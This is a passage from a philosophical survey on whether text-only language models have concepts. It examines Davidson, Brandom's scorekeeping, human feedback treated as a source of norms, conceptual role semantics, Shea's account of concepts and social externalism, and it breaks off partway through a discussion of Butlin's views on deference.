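Davidson's method of interpretation uses more evidence than a chatbot provides. An interpreter matches sentences with the conditions in which speakers accept them, but also has to rule out matches that come out correct while getting the meaning wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a theory that pairs the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" ("snow is white") with grass being green. The theory comes out correct because snow is white and grass is green. The interpreter can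 reject it partly because reading "Schnee" as a word for grass creates problems throughout the language, and partly because Germans point to snow and say "Das ist Schnee" ("that is snow"). A text-only model supplies plenty of evidence about how its sentences fit together, but none from pointing.

The difficulty is greatest for sentences whose truth changes with the circumstances. An interpreter pairs "It is raining" with rain because rain makes people accept the sentence. A chatbot accepts it when its prompt reports rain, and continues to accept it after the rain has stopped. An interpreter who relied only on these causes might conclude that the chatbot's sentence is about reports of rain. Davidson can explain why we don't draw that conclusion about a stranger who writes us a letter. We know that the stranger is a person and that people learn words like "rain" in rainy weather.

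Davidson would also have resisted the view that a model's words describe a textual world of its own, since he rejected the idea of conceptual schemes that nobody outside them could understand. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses his argument against the philosopher Beatrice Fazi, who proposes that language models create coherent, self-enclosed worlds.

Interpretationism is the more general view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain what it does. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Beliefs and desires are attributed together, and the system's internal workings are not directly relevant. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models meet this standard. One worry is that a model can only produce text, which seems to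 give little basis for attributing goals to it. They reply that we would readily attribute beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by writing.

Some of their evidence comes from economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the offer is refused, neither gets anything. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. A later version asked for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer. This is evidence that the earlier role affected the later choice, but many things other than a plan could explain a single change of this kind.

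Agents that write software provide better evidence. They break large tasks into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and change their approach when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to explain this behavior by the agent's beliefs about the code, its desire to meet the user's requirements and its intention to follow a plan. This work also comes closer to triangulation than ordinary chat does, because the agent and the user can both respond to the same program, and whether it crashes does not depend on what people tend to write about it.

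Against this, they note that the user sets the agent's goals and that agents typically start each session with no memory of the last. Neither fact seems decisive, since employees pursue goals set by others and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs. They give more weight to the fact that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. If its behaviour comes from a patchwork of training, instructions and wording, there may be no single set of goals that explains it.

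One answer is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that a model playing chess in one session need not have the same goals when it writes poetry in another. This works only if behaviour is stable within a session. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether a lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation if the model sometimes says things it does not believe. That proposal needs independent support, because a general wish to please could be made to fit almost any answer. They leave the question open and call for more tests of how stable a model's plans are when the prompt changes. A model with stable plans would satisfy interpretationism in their broad sense, but not Davidson's further requirement of a history of interacting with the world.

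### Scorekeeping

Brandom begins with reasons, whereas Davidson begins with causes. In the lecture slides *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) identifies the content of a declarative sentence with its role as a premise or conclusion. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and others can ask whether the speaker is entitled to it. According to Brandom (2018), understanding an utterance means knowing what the speaker has become committed to, what would entitle the speaker to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it.

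Brandom calls keeping track of all this "scorekeeping". Each participant keeps a score for everyone in the conversation, and the scores can differ. I might hold you to consequences of your claim that you have not noticed, or think you lack an entitlement you believe you have. Suppose Ana and Ben want to put out a campfire and find a flask of clear liquid. Ana's score for Ben might run as follows.

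| Move | What Ana takes Ben to be committed to | Whether she thinks he is entitled to "It is water" |
|---|---|---|
| Ben says that the flask contains water. | The flask contains water, so its contents will not burn and should help to put out the fire. | Yes, since she has no reason to doubt him. |
| Ana says that the liquid smells of alcohol. | The same as before. | In doubt, because the smell is a reason to think that he is wrong. |
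| Ben says that he filled the flask at a tap. | He adds a claim that would support the first one. | Yes, if she accepts his explanation. |
| Ana says that he filled a different flask. | The same as before. | No, because she rejects his explanation. |
| Ben sniffs the flask and says that it contains alcohol. | He withdraws the claim about water and takes on a claim that implies that the liquid may burn. | The question no longer arises. |
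| Ben moves the flask away from the fire. | The same as in the previous row, and he acts accordingly. | The question no longer arises. |

Most of these moves go from one claim to another. The exceptions are Ana's and Ben's reports of a smell and Ben's moving the flask. The reports are what Sellars called language-entry transitions, which go from perception to a claim. Moving the flask is what he called a language-exit transition, which goes from a claim or intention to action.

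A text-only chatbot could take over much of Ben's part. If told that somebody had filled the flask at a tap, it could conclude that the flask contains water. When told about the smell, it could question that conclusion, ask which flask came from the tap and withdraw its claim. It could also advise Ana to move the flask, but it could not sniff the liquid or move the flask itself. Brandom allows one speaker to rely on another's authority, so the chatbot might be entitled to a claim about the smell because Ana had reported it, but somebody in the conversation has to be able to smell.

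It is less clear whether the chatbot keeps score. It can list what Ana has said, spot a contradiction and explain what would resolve it, which is much of what a scorekeeper does. MacFarlane argues that if Brandom's theory is pragmatist in the strong sense of explaining meaning by what people do, this is because scorekeeping is a kind of doing, not because inferring is. If so, a system that draws all the right inferences may still lack something unless it treats itself and others as bound by what they have said.

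### Strong inferentialism and hyper-inferentialism

Inferentialists disagree about how much of a word's use belongs to its inferential role. Weak inferentialism is the view that a word must have a place in inference to have conceptual content, but may need other things as well. Strong inferentialism, which Brandom accepts, is the view that inferential role is enough. On this view, the role includes the circumstances in which people properly apply a word and the consequences of applying it, which can include what people perceive and do. Hyper-inferentialism is the view that inferences between sentences are enough, without perception or action.

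In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) suggest that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism. The difference matters more for some concepts than for others. If RED includes the practice of calling things red on seeing them, a text-only system has only part of that concept's role. It lacks a smaller part of the role of WATER, because much of what people do with that concept involves reasoning about chemistry, weather or plumbing. It lacks hardly any of the role of PRIME NUMBER, because people do not recognize prime numbers by sight or touch, so strong inferentialism requires little more than hyper-inferentialism does.

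Hyper-inferentialism is, however, an implausible account of RED. Imagine a language in which the words for red and green had matching inferential roles, so that swapping them left every good inference good. A speaker could not then tell from sentences alone which word named which colour. English is less symmetrical, because blood is red and grass is green, but that doesn't show that knowing such associations is enough to have the concept. A text-only system that meets the hyper-inferentialist standard for RED therefore meets one that most philosophers would consider too low.

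A text-only system might come closer to meeting the strong version if only the community as a whole must connect "red" with seeing red things, and individual members can rely on others for this. A blind speaker, for example, can make and challenge claims about colour without ever reporting a colour from sight. But a blind speaker can perceive and act in many other ways, whereas a text-only system must rely on other speakers for every perceptual report. The system would also have to be a member of the community in the relevant sense, which inferentialists dispute.

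### Human feedback as a source of norms

Arai and Tsugawa think that Brandom's theory explains language models better than a theory that bases meaning on truth or reference. They point to what Sellars called material inference, such as the step from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit". Speakers accept this step without first supplying the premise that all apples are fruit. Language models likewise learn from many examples which conclusions go with which premises, without anyone programming rules of logic into them. The theory does not fit models perfectly, because Brandom defines names and predicates by which substitutions preserve good inferences, and models do not sort words into these categories by any such test.

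They also argue that models do not represent the world, because their only links to it pass through people who could change the data. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", a model would probably adopt the falsehood. It probably would, but so might a child whose parents and teachers all lied to her. Someone can be deceived by testimony and still have beliefs about apples. The argument shows how heavily a model depends on its informants, which is a weaker conclusion than that it does not represent the world.

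Their most interesting proposal concerns norms. Brandom needs a difference between what speakers actually do and what they ought to do, and Arai and Tsugawa find one in the training of chatbots. Developers use people's rankings of a chatbot's answers to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, training lowers this quantity:

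−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer two points lower. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to adjust the chatbot, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Arai and Tsugawa treat negative feedback to a chatbot as a sanction, like a community treating a member's remark as out of place. On this view, the correct answer is the one the chatbot ought to give in light of the feedback, and truth for it depends on agreement between the chatbot and the people it deals with. They extend the idea to training in which models score one another's answers without human involvement.

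Feedback gives training a standard that ordinary text prediction lacks. But a rater may reject an answer because it is false, rude, dull or too long, and the score does not record which. When Ana challenges Ben, by contrast, she disputes a particular claim, and he can tell what sort of reason would answer her. Agreement among raters also doesn't make an answer true. If every rater believes that 91 is prime, they will reward a chatbot for saying so, even though 91 is divisible by 7. Brandom himself distinguishes what people take to be correct from what is correct, and he relies on this distinction when critics accuse him of relativism.

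### Being corrected and being answerable

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, objects that correction of this kind does not make a chatbot answerable for what it says. When we treat a speaker's remark as wrong, we not only classify it but also take her to have made a commitment, which we expect her to defend or give up. Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit a pattern. In Sambrotta's view, the model conforms to a rule without following it, much as a planet conforms to the laws of motion.

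This argument rests partly on the claim that a model learns only norms about which words tend to occur together. That claim underrates later training, which can reward a correct proof over a more common but invalid one. The point about answerability does not depend on the claim. A chatbot may tell one user that a medicine is safe and another that it is dangerous, and neither conversation affects the other. If developers correct the error in the next round of training, future answers improve, but nothing withdraws the earlier claim or tells the first user about the error. A person who gave such conflicting advice would owe both people an explanation.

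Philosophers have proposed several descriptions of what chatbots do instead of asserting things. One is that a chatbot speaks for someone else, as a press officer speaks for a minister, but Sambrotta replies that in most conversations nobody clearly stands behind its words. Others compare chatbots to young children, who have only part of an adult's ability to make assertions. Still others regard a conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe in which the user treats the text as if someone had asserted it. Sambrotta prefers a version of this view and calls the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to anything.

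The comparison with children deserves more weight than Sambrotta gives it. Parents hold a child to what she says before she fully understands what this involves, and this treatment helps her become a responsible speaker. Brandom also holds that the attitudes of a community's members create commitments and entitlements. If so, people could presumably create them for a chatbot by consistently treating it as answerable for what it says. A follower of Brandom can reply that the chatbot would also have to acknowledge its commitments, not just have others attribute them to it. Chatbots already withdraw claims and give reasons within a conversation when a user asks, but it is disputed whether this is acknowledgement or a good imitation of it.

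Inferentialists have not agreed on an answer. Brandom distinguishes sapience, the ability to use concepts in giving and asking for reasons, from sentience, the kind of awareness that animals have. Arai and Tsugawa leave it open whether language models are sapient. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's "Sapience Without Sentience" (2026) in connection with proposals that sapience could exist without sentience, but thinks models also lack the accountability that sapience requires. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau instead uses Brandom's ideas to argue for shifting attention from reference to commitment and accountability, because even a model that refers to things successfully may make false or unstable claims about them.

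Developers could address some of Sambrotta's complaints by building a chatbot that keeps a lasting record of its claims, checks new ones against it and notifies everyone affected when it withdraws one. The chatbot would then behave much more like a responsible speaker. Sambrotta could still ask whether it treats the record as binding or only behaves as if it does. He holds that behaviour alone cannot settle this, so he needs to explain what else could.

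## Accounts on which functional role makes a state a concept

The organization of a system's internal states might settle whether it has concepts, even if behaviour alone cannot. According to conceptual role semantics, a mental state has its content because of what causes it, which other states it leads to and what it makes the thinker do. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) includes the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances as well as its actual effects, but leaves out effects unrelated to content, such as any boost that happy thoughts give to the immune system. Brandom also explains content by inference, but he means the inferences that speakers publicly hold one another to. Conceptual role semantics, as Block understands it, concerns the causes and effects of states within a single thinker. The view therefore doesn't require a thinker to have language. An animal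 could have concepts without it, and so could a machine that processes only language, provided their states have the right roles.

The view works best for logical words. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers gives the example of a mental symbol AND, which picks out conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q lead the thinker to accept P AND Q, and if accepting P AND Q leads the thinker to accept each of them. The thinker does not need to have encountered an object called "and". Scientific terms are similar in that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems, rather than from definitions that avoid all the other terms of mechanics.

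Block distinguishes two versions of the view. On the weak version, a state has some content because it has a role in the thinker's psychology. On the strong version, the particular role also determines which content it has. A text-only system might satisfy the weak version and still lack the concept WATER, because its states could have some other content. Block also calls the view a framework rather than a theory, since its supporters disagree about which links count and how to treat mistaken ones.

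### How far a role reaches

Block calls a concept's role "short-arm" if it ends at the thinker's sense organs and muscles, and "long-arm" if it extends to the things the thinker perceives and acts on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses "short-armed" more narrowly, for roles that consist only of steps within language, excluding perception and action. The difference matters for a text-only system because it has nothing like eyes or hands. The table lists some of the links that make up an ordinary person's concept WATER.

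| Link | Where it runs | What a text-only system has |
|---|---|---|
| From "this is water" to "this will freeze if it gets cold enough" | Between thoughts | The same step, between sentences |
| From "this is water" to "this contains hydrogen and oxygen" | Between thoughts | The same step, between sentences |
| From "the floor is wet" to "a water pipe may be leaking" | Between thoughts | The same step, between sentences |
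| From the look, feel or taste of water to "this is water" | Through the senses | A step from someone's description of the look, feel or taste |
| From thirst and "this is water" to drinking | Through the body and action | Advice to drink |
| From rivers, rain and taps to thoughts about water | From the world into the thinker | A route through what people have written |

A good language model has most of these links by number, since people's beliefs about water connect mainly with other beliefs. But only the links through the senses let a thinker find out for itself that there is water here now. A text-only system can draw many conclusions from "there is water in the glass", but someone has to tell it that the water is there.

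Even the complete inner role of a person's water concept does not determine what it refers to. In Putnam's story, the two thinkers' concepts have the same inner roles but refer to different liquids, H2O and XYZ. Some defenders of conceptual role semantics therefore adopt a two-factor theory, on which meaning consists of an inner role plus a separate connection to the world, perhaps a causal one. Gilbert Harman preferred a single "long-arm" role that includes this connection. On either version, both people and text-only systems need more than inner roles to refer to water.

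It is unclear how many of the perceptual links a thinker can do without. Fodor asks how conceptual role semantics could allow him to mean the same by "Water tastes great" as Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age. Block answers that both their concepts are connected to the same stuff. This shows that two people can share the concept of water despite large differences in how they perceive it, but Keller could still taste and feel water, so it doesn't show that perception is unnecessary.

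Without perceptual links, RED loses more than WATER, as it does on strong inferentialism, because people use RED mostly to judge that something is red when they see it. PRIME NUMBER loses hardly anything. Its links run from "*n* is prime and greater than 2" to "*n* is odd", or from a successful division to "*n* is not prime", and these steps need only numerals as input and output. A system that prints the right answers has the concept only if its states actually have these effects on one another.

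### What text can teach about roles

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use conceptual role semantics to argue that language models probably already have important parts of human meaning. They were answering the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who held that a model trained only on text cannot learn meanings because it has no access to the things words refer to.

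Their first reply is that many meaningful terms have no referent. It is hard to say what object "justice" or "wit" refers to. People can think about a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible, or reason that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio. Even an ordinary object like a postage stamp can lack every feature of a typical stamp. Stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Something counts as a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

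These examples show that a term can be meaningful without a referent, but they don't show that WATER can be. Nobody has seen an accordion the size of an aphid, another of Piantadosi and Hill's examples, but that combination depends on APHID and ACCORDION, which both refer to real things. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that reference cannot determine the concept of a stamp, because nobody could have considered all the possible stamps, but externalists such as Putnam never required anyone to do that. They still treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They point out that "water" was meaningful long before anyone knew water's chemical composition, and say that the discovery enriched the concept and even led people to revise what the word referred to. Putnam would accept that the concept became richer but insist that the word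 had referred to H2O all along.

Their second reply is that a network can learn from text because text carries evidence of the conceptual roles that helped to produce it. Physicists could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes those movements. People who think of stamps as things that go on letters write sentences in which stamps, letters and deliveries appear in matching patterns, and a network that learns to predict those sentences may recover some of the thinking behind them. Much of that thinking is never written down, but Piantadosi and Hill cite mathematical work showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place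 where one belongs.

The comparisons make it plausible that a network could recover conceptual roles from text, but Piantadosi and Hill accept that whether one has done so is an empirical question. They say it can be answered only by examining how a model's internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or objective. Much of the evidence they had in 2022 concerned geometry. Models represent words as lists of numbers, or vectors, and the distances between these vectors often match people's judgements of how similar two things are. But words with similar vectors can have different inferential roles. "Hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences, so a model may give them similar vectors, but they support opposite conclusions about whether to touch the stove. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) adds similar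 evidence, reporting that the relationships among a model's representations of concepts approximate human ones. It acknowledges that the match could be closer in how concepts connect with the world, how they combine and how they are used in abstract reasoning.

In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues add an account of roles that goes beyond distance. They hold that a vector also gets its meaning from what a computation does with it. Most processors, for example, have no built-in fractions, but a programmer can store the fraction *a*/*b* as the pair (*a*, *b*) and define two operations:

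(*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*)

(*a*, *b*) × (*c*, *d*) = (*ac*, *bd*)

Adding one half and one third then gives (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6), or five sixths. The first number in each pair is the numerator only because of how the two operations treat it. Logicians call this technique, in which one system reproduces the workings of another, Church encoding. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that the words in a language model may get meaning in a similar way.

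Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that such a pattern does not determine what it is about. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model follows the rules for "and". An electronic AND gate fits the same pattern, since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its 1 and 0 could stand for true and false, but also for bright and dim or high and low voltage. If we read 1 as false and 0 as true, the same gate computes "or". They conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already say something true or false.

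They deny that a model's sentences do, for the separate reason that models lack the intentions needed to give words meaning. A defender of conceptual role semantics would answer that whole sentences also get their content from their roles. For instance, if a system asserts the sentences it marks with 1 and withdraws those it marks with 0, that is a reason to read 1 as "true". A larger network of roles rules out more rival readings, although no purely internal network will distinguish H2O from XYZ. The remaining ambiguity may be harmless for PRIME NUMBER, since many philosophers of mathematics think numbers are just positions in a structure.

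### Holism

Conceptual role semantics shares inferentialism's problem of deciding which links count towards a concept. If they all count, as holists hold, then no two speakers have quite the same concept WATER, and a person who learns something new about water acquires a new concept. The problem looks even worse for a language model, because each training step slightly changes many weights.

One response is to count only some links as part of a concept. It might be part of WATER that water is a liquid, but not that restaurants charge for it. Philosophers have suggested counting only the inferences that are valid by meaning alone, only those that a thinker finds immediately compelling, or only those that explain the rest of a word's use. The first suggestion requires a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which Quine doubted anyone could draw.

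Others say that similar concepts are enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is circular, because we would measure how similar two people's concepts are by counting the inferences they share, but two people share an inference only if it contains the same concepts. Language models may offer a way around this. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study that aligned the word vectors of models trained on different languages by matching their overall structures, without a list of translations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says the success of language models makes it more plausible that language users broadly share certain sets of inferential roles. This is only part of an answer, since the study matched distances between word vectors, not inferences. But holism gives no special reason to deny concepts to machines, because if it prevents a chatbot and its user from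 sharing the concept WATER, it also prevents two plumbers from sharing it.

Fodor and Ernest LePore also argued that the role of a phrase doesn't follow from the roles of its parts, which affects the requirement that concepts be reusable. For example, someone who fears rattling snakes infers danger from "rattling snake" without inferring it from "rattling" or from "snake". Block replies that we can leave this inference out of the meaning, or include in a word's role how it behaves alongside particular other words. The second option resembles attention in a language model, which adjusts the vector for each word based on the words before it. But the more a word's role depends on the words around it, the less it looks like a single element that a thinker reuses.

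### From roles to truth

"The flask contains water" is true if the flask has water in it, and it is hard to see how links between sentences could give the sentence this truth condition. Fodor compared one form of the view to explaining what "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means by telling someone which library book contains the sentence, which would lead them only to more words and not to Napoleon. Block replies that a word's role is something more than the word itself, and that the second factor, or a long-arm role, connects "Napoleon" with the man.

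On this reply, inner role alone is not enough for a text-only system. Millière and Buckner point out that Block himself questioned whether conceptual role is content or only helps to determine it. A text-only system would have to get its connection to water from elsewhere, and the only obvious source is the people who wrote its training data.

Fodor and LePore also asked why the two factors should match, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block reasonably says that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question. For people, a plausible answer is that the same encounters with water both produce many of their beliefs about it and connect those beliefs to it. In a text-only system, the same text would have to do both.

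Truth also requires the possibility of error. Suppose a model sorts numbers into primes and non-primes correctly, except that it calls 91 prime. We would normally say that it has the concept PRIME NUMBER and has made a mistake. But if what its states do determines which concept it has, we could equally say that it has a slightly different concept, which applies to 91, and has made no mistake. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem about people. Someone who answers 5 when asked for 57 plus 65 may be adding badly, or may be correctly using a function that differs from addition for those two numbers.

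A common reply appeals to how thinkers correct themselves. If a model classifies 91 as prime, then divides it by 7 and withdraws its answer, this suggests that it meant PRIME NUMBER all along. Block notes that some philosophers remain unconvinced, because two people might correct themselves in the same way and still mean different functions. Whatever the solution, the problem of determining what a thinker means applies to mathematicians as much as to models.

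### Sensory input and behavioural output

Block's original account required a state to mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs. Millière and Buckner object that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. Block makes the same assumption in his answer to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Block attributes understanding to a whole system with parts for perception and decision making.

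A defender of the models could count tokens as input and text as output. An agent that writes software even gets feedback on its actions, such as the error message from a program it runs. This may be enough for the weak version of conceptual role semantics, on which a state with a suitable role has some content. It isn't enough for the strong version when the concept is RED or WATER, because the particular roles of those concepts involve seeing and drinking.

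Piantadosi and Hill reply that additional senses enrich concepts but don't create meaning from nothing, and they see no reason to think that the world of a system with only one kind of input is meaningless. This answers the objection that a text-only system's word "water" means nothing, but not the objection that it means less than ours does. If concept possession comes in degrees, such a system could have a large part of WATER and a smaller part of RED. If it is all or nothing, we need to know how many links are enough, and which ones, and conceptual role semantics has no agreed answer.

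### Whether statistical links only imitate inference

Millière and Buckner also ask whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles or merely simulate them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, similarly calls it unclear whether conceptual role semantics applies to language models, because the patterns that give rise to meaning in these models do not resemble the processing the theory describes.

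Part of this worry is about where a model's links come from, but conceptual role semantics is about what a state does, not how it came to do it. People learn from repeated experience that dogs bark, and they can still infer "it barks" from "that is a dog." Millière and Buckner also suggest that a model's links may lack the force of a rule that a thinker ought to follow. That would be an objection on Brandom's account, which requires such norms, but not on versions that explain roles by causes or dispositions, such as Harman's.

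A third part is harder to answer. Some mental links are only associations, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind although nothing about pepper follows. A model that only associated "whale" with "mammal" would produce many of the same sentences as one that inferred the second from the first. The two models should respond differently when a premise changes. If a system that draws inferences is told that "whale" is now the name of a kind of ship, it should stop concluding that whales are mammals, and the change should show up in the states that produce its answer.

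On a functional-role account, a process is an inference if it has the right role. A network that reproduces that role therefore really infers, just as a program that simulates the steps of addition really adds. A critic might instead compare the network to an astronomer's model of gravity, which doesn't attract anything, and conclude that a network that models people's conceptual roles has no concepts of its own. To defend this conclusion, the critic must either show that the network's states lack the right role or reject the account.

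### Concepts as links to other systems

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a more specific account of how concepts work in people than conceptual role semantics, which leaves open which parts of a mind concepts must connect. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes a concept as a label that a thinker holds in working memory, the small store that keeps items available for immediate use. A thinker can combine labels freely, much as speakers combine words. Each label also gives access to a body of information, some of it in special-purpose systems for vision, movement, navigation and judging what is good or bad. Shea calls concepts "plug-and-play" devices because they connect general reasoning with these systems.

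To decide whether a chair will fit in your car, you would probably picture the chair and turn it around in your mind rather than measure both and reason from the measurements. Shea argues that much of the inference then takes place in the systems for vision and movement. Only the result, that the chair will fit, has to appear as a thought made up of CHAIR, FIT and CAR. When you ask yourself the way to the pub, you are aware of even less of the process, because it uses a spatial map and the answer simply comes to mind.

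Shea deliberately leaves open what makes a concept refer to one thing and not another. His account is about what concepts do in thinking, and it is compatible with several theories of content. The account has a problem that resembles holism. In a review of the book, Machery (2026) notes that thinking about cats can make him think about poetry. If everything that a concept can bring to mind belongs to its body of information, the concept CAT is a label for nearly everything he knows. Including only information about cats would not help, since it is unclear what makes a motor routine, for example, "about" cats.

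Fisher applies the account to language models in *Distinctively Human*. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can picture it there and imagine the sound of the bees. A chatbot can list sensible reasons for and against, but it has never seen, smelled or picked lavender, and Fisher argues that it therefore cannot simulate doing so. She concludes that language models fail the plug-and-play test for having concepts. She adds that they seem to have no long-term memory of facts about lavender, because they generate each answer afresh. This second point is weaker, because a model's weights persist from one prompt to the next and shape everything it writes about lavender, which is at least a form of storage.

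Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that current models cannot run the same kinds of simulation as people, but he does not accept that they therefore lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that researchers can define in several ways. A rich definition could require working memory, control of attention and access to special-purpose systems. A narrow one could require only the ability to combine representations freely, so that young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would count as having concepts. A text-only system could have the concepts RED, WATER and PRIME NUMBER on the narrow definition, but having them would not give it the forms of thinking that the additional abilities in the rich definition make possible in people.

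Shea is also unsure whether current models lack special-purpose systems. Some studies of internal states suggest that models learn from text how colours resemble one another, and he asks whether such a model has a representation of colour space in which it could run a simulation. Storing the similarities would not be enough, since the model would also have to use them to work something out, such as which colour lies between two others. Developers can add images, video or a robot's controls, which might supply more of what Fisher finds missing. It may be harder to combine these representations into a single picture of a situation, and Shea leaves open whether current systems are close to doing so or far from it.

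## Borrowed reference: getting content from a language community

Most people who talk about uranium or Napoleon have never come across either. They can talk about them because they learned the words from other speakers, some of whom had encountered uranium or met Napoleon. Social externalism is the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on their language community. If people can borrow reference from one another, a language model might be able to borrow it from the people who wrote its training text.

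### Concepts that people only partly understand

Putnam set his story about H2O and XYZ before anyone knew any chemistry, so speakers on Earth and on Twin Earth, where the rivers contain XYZ, believe the same things about what they call "water". Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that we can truly say there is no water on Twin Earth. They argue that "water" already meant H2O before chemists worked out its composition, because the chemists discovered something about water and did not give the word a new meaning. The difference between the two groups of speakers is the history of the word, which people on Earth have always used for H2O.

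Twin Earth shows that reference depends on a speaker's surroundings, and another of Putnam's examples shows that it also depends on other people. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is still false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation is that she defers to experts, using the word for whatever tree they use it for.

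Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in 1979. A man who has had arthritis for years, and has many true beliefs about it, tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh. According to Burge, he had believed something false about arthritis, so he already had the concept ARTHRITIS. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for painful thighs as well. His belief there would be true, and it would be about a different condition. Nothing inside him has changed, so the difference in his belief must come from how the community uses the word.

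The man takes the doctor's correction as information about his disease and does not defend his remark as true in his own sense. This counts against the objection that he had a private concept that covered thighs and merely picked the wrong word for it. It is less clear how much a thinker can misunderstand a concept and still have it. Burge also described someone who suspects that sofas are religious artefacts, and credited that person with the concept SOFA, but other philosophers think that a thinker whose understanding is too thin or too strange no longer shares the concept.

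### Butlin on medical chatbots and GPT-3

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used social externalism to argue that chatbots could have human concepts even if they only ever exchanged text. His example was a medical chatbot, more capable than any then on sale, that would ask patients about their symptoms and recommend what to do. To understand "I have a rash", it would need the concept RASH.

Butlin set two requirements for having a concept such as SKIN. A system must be able to use representations of skin in its processing and to recombine them as the generality constraint demands. Following the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, he distinguished a weak form of recombination from a stronger one. In the weak form, an animal that can represent a green fruit and a blue bug might be able to represent a blue fruit, but only when it sees one. In the stronger form, a thinker can combine the parts without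 such a prompt and do something useful with the result. A good medical chatbot would need the stronger form. When a patient mentions a rash, it might hypothesize that the patient has shingles, even though nobody has mentioned shingles, and choose its next question to test this.

Butlin based his requirement about representation on the view that a descriptive representation has the function of carrying information about something, and that the parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is supposed to do. The chatbot is supposed to reach the right diagnosis, which normally depends on its internal record of the patient's condition being accurate. He therefore thought that the record would represent the red skin on the patient's calf as well as the words the patient typed.

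Butlin denied that GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, could do the same. He argued that its function was to continue texts in likely ways, which required it to represent only words and their patterns. It could therefore represent the word "skin" but not skin itself. He considered the objection that GPT-3 had answered 64.3 percent of the questions on a trivia test without any worked examples, so perhaps it represented facts, such as that John succeeded Richard I as king of England. Butlin replied that it might only represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He preferred this explanation because he expected GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. Another objection was that people used GPT-3 for tasks that had nothing to do with predicting text. Butlin answered that such uses had not shaped the model, so they did not change what it represented.

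Butlin reached this conclusion about the systems of 2021 and has since modified his position, as Grindrod (2024) notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Today's chatbots receive a great deal of training after text prediction, so by Butlin's own test they are closer to his medical chatbot than to GPT-3. His argument about base models was also open to question when he made it, because people repeat common misconceptions too, and we do not conclude that they represent only sentences. A model with limited storage might also predict sentences about medieval kings better if it kept track of who succeeded whom.

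### Three ways of sharing a concept

A system can represent skin in some way without sharing the human concept SKIN. Butlin considered three explanations of how people share concepts and argued that each would also apply to chatbots.

Putnam and Burge explain borrowed reference by deference. A thinker defers if it is disposed to change its use of a concept when it learns that experts use the word differently. Suppose a patient gets a rash after drawing on his arm with a marker pen, and a chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo. The patient corrects it, and it stops using "tattoo" for drawings in pen. Butlin thought this disposition would give the chatbot the concept TATTOO. Chatbots do accept such corrections, though a correction in one conversation normally doesn't affect the next. They may also accept wrong corrections. A chatbot that agreed with whoever spoke last would not be deferring to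 experts, so the disposition has to be somewhat selective.

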